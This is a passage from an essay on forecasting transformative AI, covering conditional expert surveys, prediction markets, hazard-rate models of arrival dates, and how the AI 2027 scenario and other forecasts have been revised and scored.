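Karger and colleagues used nearly the same scenarios in their economic survey. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who took eight hours on average to complete the survey. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.0% if progress was slow, 2.6% if it was moderate and 3.3% if it was rapid. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Weighting the growth figures by those probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the median economist's overall forecast.

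Individual economists were less consistent. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of them gave answers that contradicted each other, at least after the researchers fitted curves to them. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and is sure that growth would then exceed 4%, can't consistently give growth above 4% an overall chance of only 10%. Asking for the overall forecast as well as the conditional ones exposes such mistakes.

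About 95% of the variance in the growth forecasts for 2030 was within scenarios, and only 5% came from not knowing which scenario would happen. Assuming rapid progress made the forecasts less certain, raising their standard deviation by a third. A planner who assumes an early arrival may therefore face a wider range of outcomes than one who makes no assumption about timing. Some of the spread may come from how respondents understood the scenarios, since those who departed from the descriptions mostly imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

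The survey also shows how easily a conditional forecast turns into a claim about effects. The median economist expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress was rapid by 2030, and 59.2% if it was slow. Karger and colleagues multiplied the gap by the adult population of about 270 million and rounded down to 10 million lost jobs. They warn in a footnote that rapid-progress worlds probably differ from slow ones in other ways, so the gap isn't a clean measure of AI's effect.

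They did ask some causal questions about policies, telling respondents to estimate how much each policy would change growth by itself and to ignore the political conditions that might lead a government to adopt it. The median economist thought that paying to retrain displaced workers would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Without that instruction, economists might have associated retraining with a weak economy, reasoning that governments pay for it when many people are losing their jobs.

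In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophes in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on the scenario for 2030:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase is more than twelvefold for 2030. Optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress itself would increase risk by leaving less time to adapt. But the ratio may also reflect whatever made progress rapid, such as a reckless race between companies.

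Estimates of very small probabilities like these depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events such as lightning strikes.

The scenarios fix what AI can do by 2030, but a few forecasters have estimated the risk for each arrival date. One did so on the Effective Altruism Forum some years ago, when AGI before 2025 was still a possibility:

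| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Chance of existential catastrophe if so |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives an overall risk of about 50%, which was also the forecaster's initial guess. Readers who disagree about the dates can substitute their own probabilities. If someone now gives arrival between 2025 and 2030 a 50% chance and divides the rest among the later periods in the original proportions, the overall risk becomes 55%. These are one person's guesses, but they show that a large change in the expected date can have a small effect on the total.

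### Conditions that change forecasts

Assuming a condition that forecasters already expect can't change their forecasts much. If an event has a 20% chance overall and the condition has a 90% chance, the event's chance given the condition is at most 20/90, or about 22%.

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants then imagined that AI had beaten people at research tasks lasting about a day. Both groups thought this would tell them little, because many of them expected it by 2027 anyway. When they imagined that AI had beaten people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' rose only to 20.5%, which closed most of the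 gap between the two groups' medians.

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed about what acceleration would do. The experts gave a median chance of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling within a year. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained, perhaps partly because the groups understood the condition differently. The experts generally took it to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. With 18 participants, these results are only suggestive.

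Interviews can help find conditions that matter. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and wrote 75 questions whose answers might change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They collected conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters. On average, the interview-based questions that would resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. "Informative" refers to how much the superforecasters expected the answers to change their minds, and people may be poor judges of that.

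### Conditional markets

A conditional prediction market cancels all trades and refunds the traders if its condition isn't met. In the example with two kinds of world, the technology had a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, and there was an 18% chance that progress would be fast and the technology would arrive by then. A contract on this example could pay $1 if progress is fast, with a refund unless the technology arrives by 2030. The buyer would have a 25% chance of not being refunded and, leaving refunds aside, would receive 18 cents on average. The buyer would therefore break even at a price of 0.18/0.25, or 72 cents, which matches the conditional probability of fast progress given arrival by 2030.

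Refunds weaken the incentive to get the price right. If the condition has a 14% chance, like rapid progress in the economists' survey, a trader who buys a contract priced 10 cents too low can expect to gain only 1.4 cents, after waiting years for the result. Forecasting websites that don't use money have the same problem, because they normally annul a conditional question if its condition fails, since nobody can observe what would have happened. If progress isn't rapid by 2030, nobody can score the economists' forecasts for rapid progress.

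One way around this is to ask two ordinary questions, whether the condition will be met and whether both the condition and the outcome will happen. Both questions always resolve, and dividing the second answer by the first gives the conditional probability. This works badly when the condition is unlikely. If the answers are 2% and 1%, the conditional probability is 50%, but an error of half a percentage point in the second answer would make it 25% or 75%.

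Questions about extinction have the further problem that no forecaster would survive to be rewarded for predicting it correctly. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, has a combined estimate of 2% from 142 forecasters. A forecaster who cares only about their score has no reason to give a higher number, even if they believe it.

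Market prices also measure association rather than causal effect. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* is a play-money market on whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Its prices have implied a 45% chance of this if someone shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050, and 13% if nobody does. Very few people have traded in it, so the numbers mean little. But even a busy market could reasonably show a higher probability given a shutdown, because shutdowns happen mostly in worlds where AI has become dangerous. Shutting down a dangerous AI presumably makes people safer, but a government that took the prices as advice would conclude that it should leave such systems running.

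### Writing a conditional question

Someone who wants to know how the economy would look after an early arrival of AGI could write the question like this:

1. Decide whether the question is about evidence or effects. For evidence, ask forecasters to suppose they have learned that AGI arrived early. For effects, name an action that would bring it forward, and tell them to ignore the reasons why anyone might take it.
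2. Define the condition so that a stranger could check it. "AGI arrives early" could become "between 1 January 2029 and 31 December 2030, most of a named panel agrees that AGI exists", with a definition of AGI attached. Small differences matter. The American order against Anthropic's models did not count as a restriction on release in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, because the models were already out.
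3. Define the outcome just as precisely, for example as American economic growth above 5% in 2032.
4. Ask about the alternatives too, including later arrival and no arrival at all, so that every possible world fits exactly one of them.
5. Ask for the probability of each alternative and for an overall forecast of the outcome. If the conditional forecasts, weighted by those probabilities, don't average to the overall one, let the forecaster revise them.
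6. Ask forecasters to describe the world they pictured, since two people may read different things into the same condition.
7. Say in advance who will judge the result and what happens if the condition isn't met. If it probably won't be, add related questions that will resolve within a year or two, so that the forecasters get at least some scores.

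## What follows if the date passes without arrival

Suppose 2030 ends and the technology has not arrived. The forecaster can rule out every world in which it would have arrived by then, and slow-progress worlds make up a larger share of those that remain. In the two-world example, the probability of fast progress falls from 30% to 16%. Each year without arrival has a smaller effect of the same kind, because it rules out a larger share of the fast worlds than of the slow ones.

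Forecasters can track the chance of arrival as time passes without it by using the *hazard rate*, the probability of arrival in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 0.10 a year means roughly a 10% chance of arrival in the coming year.

### A constant hazard that nobody knows

In the simplest model, each possible world has its own hazard, which never changes, but the forecaster doesn't know which world is the real one. A gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities, describes the forecaster's uncertainty. It has two settings, a shape and a rate. With a shape of 1 and a rate of 10 years, the mean hazard is 1/10, or 0.10 a year, and low hazards are more likely than high ones. The chance that the technology has still not arrived after t years is then:

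P(T > t) = 10 / (10 + t)

The probability of no arrival within five years is 10/15, so the probability of arrival is one third. The mean hazard is 0.167 in the worlds where the technology arrives by then and 0.067 in the worlds where it does not. Going t years without arrival adds t to the rate parameter of the distribution over hazards, so after five years the mean hazard has dropped from 1/10 to 1/15.

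The chance of arrival in the next year starts at 9.1% and falls to 6.3% after five years without arrival. (It starts slightly below 10% because the technology can arrive only once, and high-hazard worlds tend to drop out before the year ends.)

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, recommend a formula of the same form for events that have never happened. If an event hasn't happened in T years of watching, the chance that it won't happen in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). A rate of 10 years is therefore like having watched for ten years without an arrival and knowing nothing else.

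The formula's result depends heavily on when the forecaster starts counting. If the count starts in 1956, when AI research began with a workshop at Dartmouth College, seventy years without AGI give a 1.4% chance that it arrives in the next year. If it starts in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, nine years without AGI give a 10% chance. Neither figure reflects what AI can do. Sevilla and Erdil prefer methods that use such information, and warn that their rule does badly when the observation period is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

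### Learning about the hazard and changes in it

Demographers built models like this to study death rates. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) used "frailty" for differences in people's risk of death that researchers can't observe. The frailest people tend to die first, so the survivors are hardier on average, even if no individual has become hardier. In a forecast, arrival corresponds to death and fast-progress worlds correspond to frail people, so the worlds still without the technology after the date passes tend to be those with slower progress.

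Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This may be because people settle down, or because there are two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant hazard. In one of their illustrations, 80% of a group have a hazard of 0.06 and the rest 0.01. The average hazard falls from 0.05 to about 0.022 after 50 periods, although no individual's hazard has changed.

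Their oil example is closer to research. Oil companies tend to find the biggest and easiest fields first, so each new discovery can take more drilling even as geologists get better at finding oil. So a falling rate of discovery doesn't show that the searchers have become less able.

A planner who confuses the two explanations can make a bad decision. Suppose the estimated hazard of a technology falls from 0.10 to 0.067 after five years without success. A research agency might conclude that the work has become less productive and cut its budget. In the constant-hazard model, the work is as productive as it was at the start, and the agency has only learned that the work was probably always less productive than the agency had hoped.

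Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give an equation that separates the two effects. Applied to possible worlds, it is:

change in the mean hazard = average change in each world's hazard − variance of the hazards

The learning effect lowers the mean hazard at a rate equal to the variance, which starts at 0.01 in the example. If no world's hazard changes, the mean falls at a rate of 0.01 a year at first, then more slowly because the remaining worlds are more alike. If every world's hazard instead grew by about 10% a year, this growth would cancel the learning effect, and the forecaster's mean hazard would stay at 0.10 however long the wait. With faster growth, the mean would rise.

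After five years without arrival, a change in circumstances could matter more than everything the forecaster has learned from waiting:

| Each world's hazard after year five | Chance of arrival in the next year |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 6.3% |
| Falls to a third | 2.2% |
| Doubles | 11.8% |

A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objected that such rules ignore improvements in technology, which should make AGI more likely over time. This is a good reason to expect hazards to rise. In the earlier model of distance and speed, every world gets closer to the goal each year. Suppose a forecaster's arrival dates follow a bell curve centred on the start of 2032, with a standard deviation of three years. At the start of 2026, the chance of arrival in the next year is about 2.6%. If nothing has arrived by the start of 2030, that chance is about 16%. It rises because the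 remaining worlds, though slower than average, are four years further along.

The hazard can also fall and then rise. Vaupel and Yashin show this with two equal groups, one with a constant high hazard and one whose hazard starts near zero and climbs. The average falls as the first group drops out, and then the second group's rising hazard pushes the average back up. In AI this could happen if today's methods either succeed soon or fail, while a slower approach matures.

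A published timeline distribution implies a hazard for each period, meaning the chance that the technology arrives then if it hasn't already. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 experts when someone would create a computer system capable of subjective experience, which is a different threshold from AGI. The median answers were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The implied hazard is 2.9% a year in the 2030s, 1.8% in the 2040s and 0.7% in the half-century after that. The experts might expect progress to slow, or they might think that if nobody has created a digital mind by 2050, it is probably very hard or impossible. The percentages are consistent with both explanations.

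### This decade or much later

Some forecasters expect a real fall in the hazard of AGI around 2030. Dwarkesh Patel made this case in a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), with the slogan "this decade or bust". Companies had been increasing the computing power used to train the best AI systems more than fourfold a year. Patel argued that this couldn't continue past 2030 because there wouldn't be enough chips, electricity or money. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easiest improvements.

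Patel used "bust" to mean that AGI would be less likely to arrive in each later year, not that it would never arrive. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work. If such dates passed without AI reaching that level, the world could look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

A simple calculation shows how large the fall could be. Suppose AGI needs some unknown amount of computing power, and each tenfold increase has a 20% chance of being enough if the previous ones weren't. If computing power grows fourfold a year, each year covers 60% of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and the chance of arrival is about 13% a year. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, each year covers only 18%, and the chance drops to about 4%.

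Funding has not run out yet. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion planned in January, though not all of this is for AI. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, not weak demand.

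Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies invested about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has grown by about 70% a year since then. At that rate it would pass $6 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of current US GDP. Patel's premise therefore still looks sound. Spending can grow this fast for a few more years, but not for another decade unless the economy grows much faster.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in computing would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. The algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power, and improvements may get harder to find. Slower growth in computing therefore holds back both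 parts, and the model reduces to:

growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of computing power

If computing power doubles each year instead of quadrupling, its logarithmic growth rate halves. The horizon would then take 14 months to double, instead of the 7 months derived from METR's data for 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with computing power in roughly a straight line, as the theory predicts, with some levelling off at the top. The researchers call this result consistent with the theory but not decisive.

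The forecast used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If growth halves, a milestone that was one year away is delayed by one year, and one that was five years away is delayed by five.

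The dates are already outdated. Public models had reached METR's 27-hour mark by November 2026. A working month is about 170 hours, so even with a seven-month doubling time, AI would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2028. The slowdown could not have much effect by then, though it could still delay harder milestones.

### What could keep the hazard up

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately assumed no software-only feedback loop, in which AI keeps improving its own software without needing more chips. In their main model, progress in algorithms depends only on experiments, so adding millions of AI researchers would change nothing. An appendix adds human researchers as a second input. In that version, a fast enough increase in research labour can make up for slower growth in computing, and AI could supply that labour.

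A reader who had worked on *AI 2027* objected to Patel that algorithms will improve much faster once AI can do all of a company's coding, and faster still once it takes over the rest of AI research. Advances that seem likely to come in 2032 could then arrive in the same year as the automated coder. The reader gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date.

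Events in 2026 support the reader's view. If AI labour has already doubled the pace of AI research, as Davidson thinks, then that pace doesn't depend on computing power alone, though a chip shortage could still limit the speedup later.

Investment could also last longer than Patel expected. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. If revenue from AI grows large enough, it can fund further expansion, and if AI speeds up growth across the economy, a trillion dollars becomes a smaller share of output. But such a speedup may itself count as the arrival of transformative AI, in which case the hazard after 2030 no longer matters.

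A third possibility is that AGI requires a discovery rather than a certain amount of computing power. In the calculation above, the hazard fell because it depended on *growth* in computing. If growth slowed, companies would still have the data centres they had already built. If each year of experiments on that hardware has about the same chance of producing the missing idea, the hazard stays level. It would fall only if researchers ran out of promising ideas or companies stopped funding the search.

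These objections are more convincing today than they would be after a long wait. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI can greatly speed up its own research. If it can, AGI has an 85% chance of arriving by 2032, and if it can't, a 25% chance. Out of 100 worlds, AGI fails to arrive by 2032 in 9 of the 60 where AI can greatly speed up its own research and in 30 of the 40 where it can't. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2032, the probability that AI can do this therefore falls from 60% to about 23%. A forecaster can reject "this decade or bust" now because AI might accelerate its own progress, and still expect a low yearly chance of arrival in the 2030s if AGI hasn't arrived by 2032.

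### Revising a forecast each year

A year without arrival is usually weak evidence, because arrival was unlikely in any one year even if progress was fast. Evidence about progress during that year can easily matter more.

Suppose fast and slow worlds are equally likely, and the technology has a 20% chance of arriving each year in fast worlds and a 3% chance in slow ones. The forecaster picks a difficult test and estimates in advance that, if the technology doesn't arrive this year, AI will pass the test in 60% of fast worlds and 20% of slow ones.

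| What the forecaster learns | Chance of a fast world | Chance of arrival next year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 11.5% |
| No arrival | 45% | 10.7% |
| No arrival, and AI passes the test | 71% | 15.1% |
| No arrival, and AI fails the test | 29% | 8.0% |

If AI passes, the technology looks closer at the end of the year than at the beginning, even though it didn't arrive that year. This is how the AI Futures Project could move its forecast dates earlier during 2026.

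The forecaster should choose the test and the percentages before the year begins, since it is easy to decide afterwards that one expected the result all along. Two tests of nearly the same skill should count as little more than one. If circumstances change, for example because investors pull out or a government restricts training, the forecaster should change the 20% and the 3%. Changing only the odds between fast and slow worlds would treat a new obstacle as if it had been there from the start.

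The forecaster also needs to give some weight to the possibility that the technology will never arrive. Each year without arrival makes this more likely, and the increase is larger if the alternatives predicted early success. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, illustrates this with someone who thought in 1956 that AGI had a 20% chance of being impossible. Suppose they assigned the other 80% to a rule that gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year. By 2020, the chance that AGI was impossible would have risen to 92%, leaving a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036. If the rule instead gave a 1% chance for the first year, the chance of impossibility would have risen only to 29%, leaving a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036. The more optimistic rule produces the lower forecast because so many years of failure nearly rule it out. Davidson's figures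 deliberately ignore what AI could do by 2020, so they illustrate the method and are not a current forecast.

### Why a median can move later without a mistake

If a forecaster gave a one-third chance of arrival within five years and those years pass without it, that third of the distribution is ruled out. The new median is the date that splits the remaining two thirds in half, which is the date by which the original forecast gave a 67% chance of arrival. Unless other evidence points to faster progress, the median has to move later.

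In the gamma example, the median wait at the start of 2026 is ten years, so the median date is 2036. After five years without arrival, the median remaining wait is 15 years, and the median date is 2046. Each year of waiting makes the median date two years later, one for the year that has passed and one for what the forecaster has learned about the hazard. With the bell curve centred on 2032, four years of waiting made the median only about a year later, because few of the worlds had an arrival before 2030.

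The forecaster could have predicted in 2026 that the median would probably move later. Arrival by 2036 then had a 50% chance. In 2031, that figure would be 100% if the technology had arrived (a one-third chance) or 25% if it hadn't (a two-thirds chance). The weighted average is the original 50%, because the smaller chance of arrival by 2031 balances the larger chance of a later median.

People joke that fusion power is always thirty years away. A forecaster who knew that its hazard was a constant 2.3% a year could correctly give a median of thirty years every year until it arrived. The joke is still a fair criticism if the forecast stays the same for long enough. With that hazard, the chance of waiting sixty years without success is only 25%, so a forecaster who has waited that long should start to suspect that the true hazard is lower.

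The probability a forecaster gave to what happened is a better test than whether the median moved. Someone who was 90% sure the technology would arrive within five years gave a 10% chance to its not arriving by then, while someone who gave arrival a one-third chance gave non-arrival 67%. If the two seemed equally credible beforehand, the second is almost seven times as credible once the five years have passed without arrival, even though both medians have moved later.

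## How to tell whether fast-progress worlds get too much weight

People who doubt that transformative AI will arrive soon often complain that fast-progress worlds get too much weight. Some mean that forecasters give these worlds a higher probability than the evidence supports. Others mean that fast progress gets too much public discussion for its probability, as it would if it had a 30% chance but took up 70% of articles and conference talks. Still others mean that governments and charities devote too much of their effort to preparing for it.

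Giving fast-progress worlds more weight than their probability is an error by definition only in forecasts, which should match the probabilities. Discussion and plans have other purposes. If geologists give a volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, people in the nearby town will reasonably spend more than a fifth of their time talking about it, and the mayor should prepare for an evacuation. Ord, who uses the volcano example, criticises ministers who pick whichever arrival date suits them on the grounds that experts can't rule it out.

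Heavy discussion of fast progress can still lead to bad forecasts, because people who read about little else may come to think it more likely than the evidence supports.

### How *AI 2027* got its date

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* is the best-known case. In the story, AI takes over nearly all of a leading company's coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

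Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained the choice of year on AXRP. The team began drafting in early 2024, when the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of about 2027. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's own was around 2031. Setting the story later would have meant a lot of rewriting, and everyone on the team still thought 2027 was at or near the most likely year.

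In a later online discussion, one reader argued that authors with those medians should have set the story in 2029 or 2030. The reader found it disingenuous to pick the most likely year, and worried that once 2027 had passed uneventfully, people would dismiss the authors as always wrong. One of the authors replied that the most likely year is a fair choice if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the writers are open about the choice, but conceded that a compromise between the team's dates would probably have been reasonable too. Another reader thought an early date could be more prudent, because people need warning of a serious danger even if it probably won't come that soon.

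By the author's standard, 2027 was a reasonable year to write about, but being open about that choice was harder because the title included the year and not the median forecasts.

A detailed story also tends to have the technology arrive sooner than its writer's median forecast. One commenter compared it to a project that should take four months if you add up the steps, but six once you allow for delays, some of which nobody can name in advance. Lifland described a similar problem with surprises in general. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once in three years. A writer who always picks the most likely next event leaves out every surprise, including those that cause delays.

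### The most likely year and the rest of the forecast

Earlier in 2026, Ord compared Kokotajlo's distribution at the time with his own. They used different thresholds.

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and is doubling the pace of science and technology |
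| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| 80% interval | 2027 to after 2050 | 3 to 100 years away |

Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, but it gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord divided it by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Anyone who takes 2028 as the expected date ignores the other 73% of the forecast. The mean doesn't help either, because it depends heavily on the 10% of the distribution that falls after the 80% interval, and it doesn't exist if the forecast includes any chance that the technology never arrives.

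Some of the eight-year gap between the medians may come from their different thresholds, since AI could match the best experts some time before it doubles the pace of science. Ord thinks some disputes about dates arise because people describe different parts of similar distributions. On his own distribution, for example, one person could correctly say that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than just a few.

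Individual forecasts can stay wide even when the median is close. In August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030.

Readers also often lose the condition attached to a date. Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose "likely" means 65%, and a reader gives such a slowdown a 30% chance and thinks it would rule out arrival that year. That reader's overall chance of arrival in 2027 is 70% of 65%, or about 46%, which is no longer likely. Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause or a much slower pace. If companies take that advice, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher and the forecast could still have been a good one.

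### Criticism of the model behind the date

A computational physicist who worked through the code of the original *AI 2027* timelines model in 2025 criticised the forecast because, in many runs, the time horizon becomes infinite within four years, however low it starts and however long a horizon full automation requires. In these runs, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so if the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. When someone else lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

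The physicist also objected that the model treated the 10% as if the forecasters knew it exactly. Lifland read the critique before it came out, accepted some of its points, disagreed with others and added uncertainty about the 10% to a new version. He still thinks the horizon should grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. This is a reasonable argument that growth must speed up eventually, but it doesn't show when. Lifland told AXRP that one of the method's two big limitations was that the shape of the curve is hard to set.

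Five forecasters from the company FutureSearch adapted the *AI 2027* model in early 2025. They expected superhuman coders later than the AI Futures Project did, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. Over 2025 the AI Futures Project moved towards that view. In December it replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, mainly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The team attributed more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence about AI.

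The critics had good reason to say that the early dates rested on weak assumptions. Evidence from 2026 then led the team to move its dates earlier, to about where they had started. That doesn't show the old model was sound, because it could have given roughly the right date for bad reasons.

### Who takes part in the discussion

People who expect transformative AI soon have more reason to spend time talking about it. A writer for Understanding AI went to The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and found many people convinced that AGI was coming, including Kokotajlo, and fewer who thought AI was practically useless.

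Suppose 20 of 100 researchers give AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and the other 80 give it 10%, for an average of 20%. If half of the first group but only a tenth of the second speak in public, and none of them exaggerate, the audience hears ten people say 60% and eight say 10%, for an average of about 38%.

The audience can't simply correct the figure back to 20%, because the people who study a question most closely may also know the most about it. A panel that recruits by profession, like the Forecasting Research Institute's, avoids some of this problem.

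Forecasters also get more attention after a success, so a period of fast progress makes the people who predicted it famous, whether they understood the technology or got lucky. For example, in 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader could mistake for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it. One good forecast is some evidence of understanding, but if progress had been slow, different forecasters would be famous.

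### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts have mostly given fast progress too little weight, although it could get too much in any of these ways. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier expectations. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

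| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
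| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were higher than most people's but still far too low. On mathematics, Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

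Todd gives two main reasons for the misses. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

The halfway numbers are less damning than they look, because a forecaster who gives two trends equal odds and reports the midpoint will miss whichever trend continues. That miss doesn't show that equal odds were unreasonable beforehand. A range wide enough to include both trends would have been a better forecast than the midpoint alone.

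METR's measurements show the fast trend continuing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after METR revised that estimate early in 2026, forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The 3.6-month figure, from November, shows no slowdown so far.

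Some forecasters may have been too quick to declare themselves wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster describes making a median prediction of a 24-hour 50% time horizon by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the previous version had reached five, and the forecaster concluded that the prediction was too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, though the comparison is rough because the figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks.

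Some forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* of having seen fairly good arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. It didn't, though by this measure progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate. Forecasters surveyed at the start of 2025 expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

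### How *AI 2027* has scored

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated how fast each quantity in its own scenario had moved compared with the pace it had predicted. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The average across the 15 quantitative predictions was 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the group preferred not to give one topic so much weight. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

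OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%.

Dividing the story's timeline by the relative pace of progress gives revised dates. In the story, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. At 65% of that pace, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

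By August they put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. Revenue was far ahead of the scenario by then. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI progress as much as it did five months later in the scenario.

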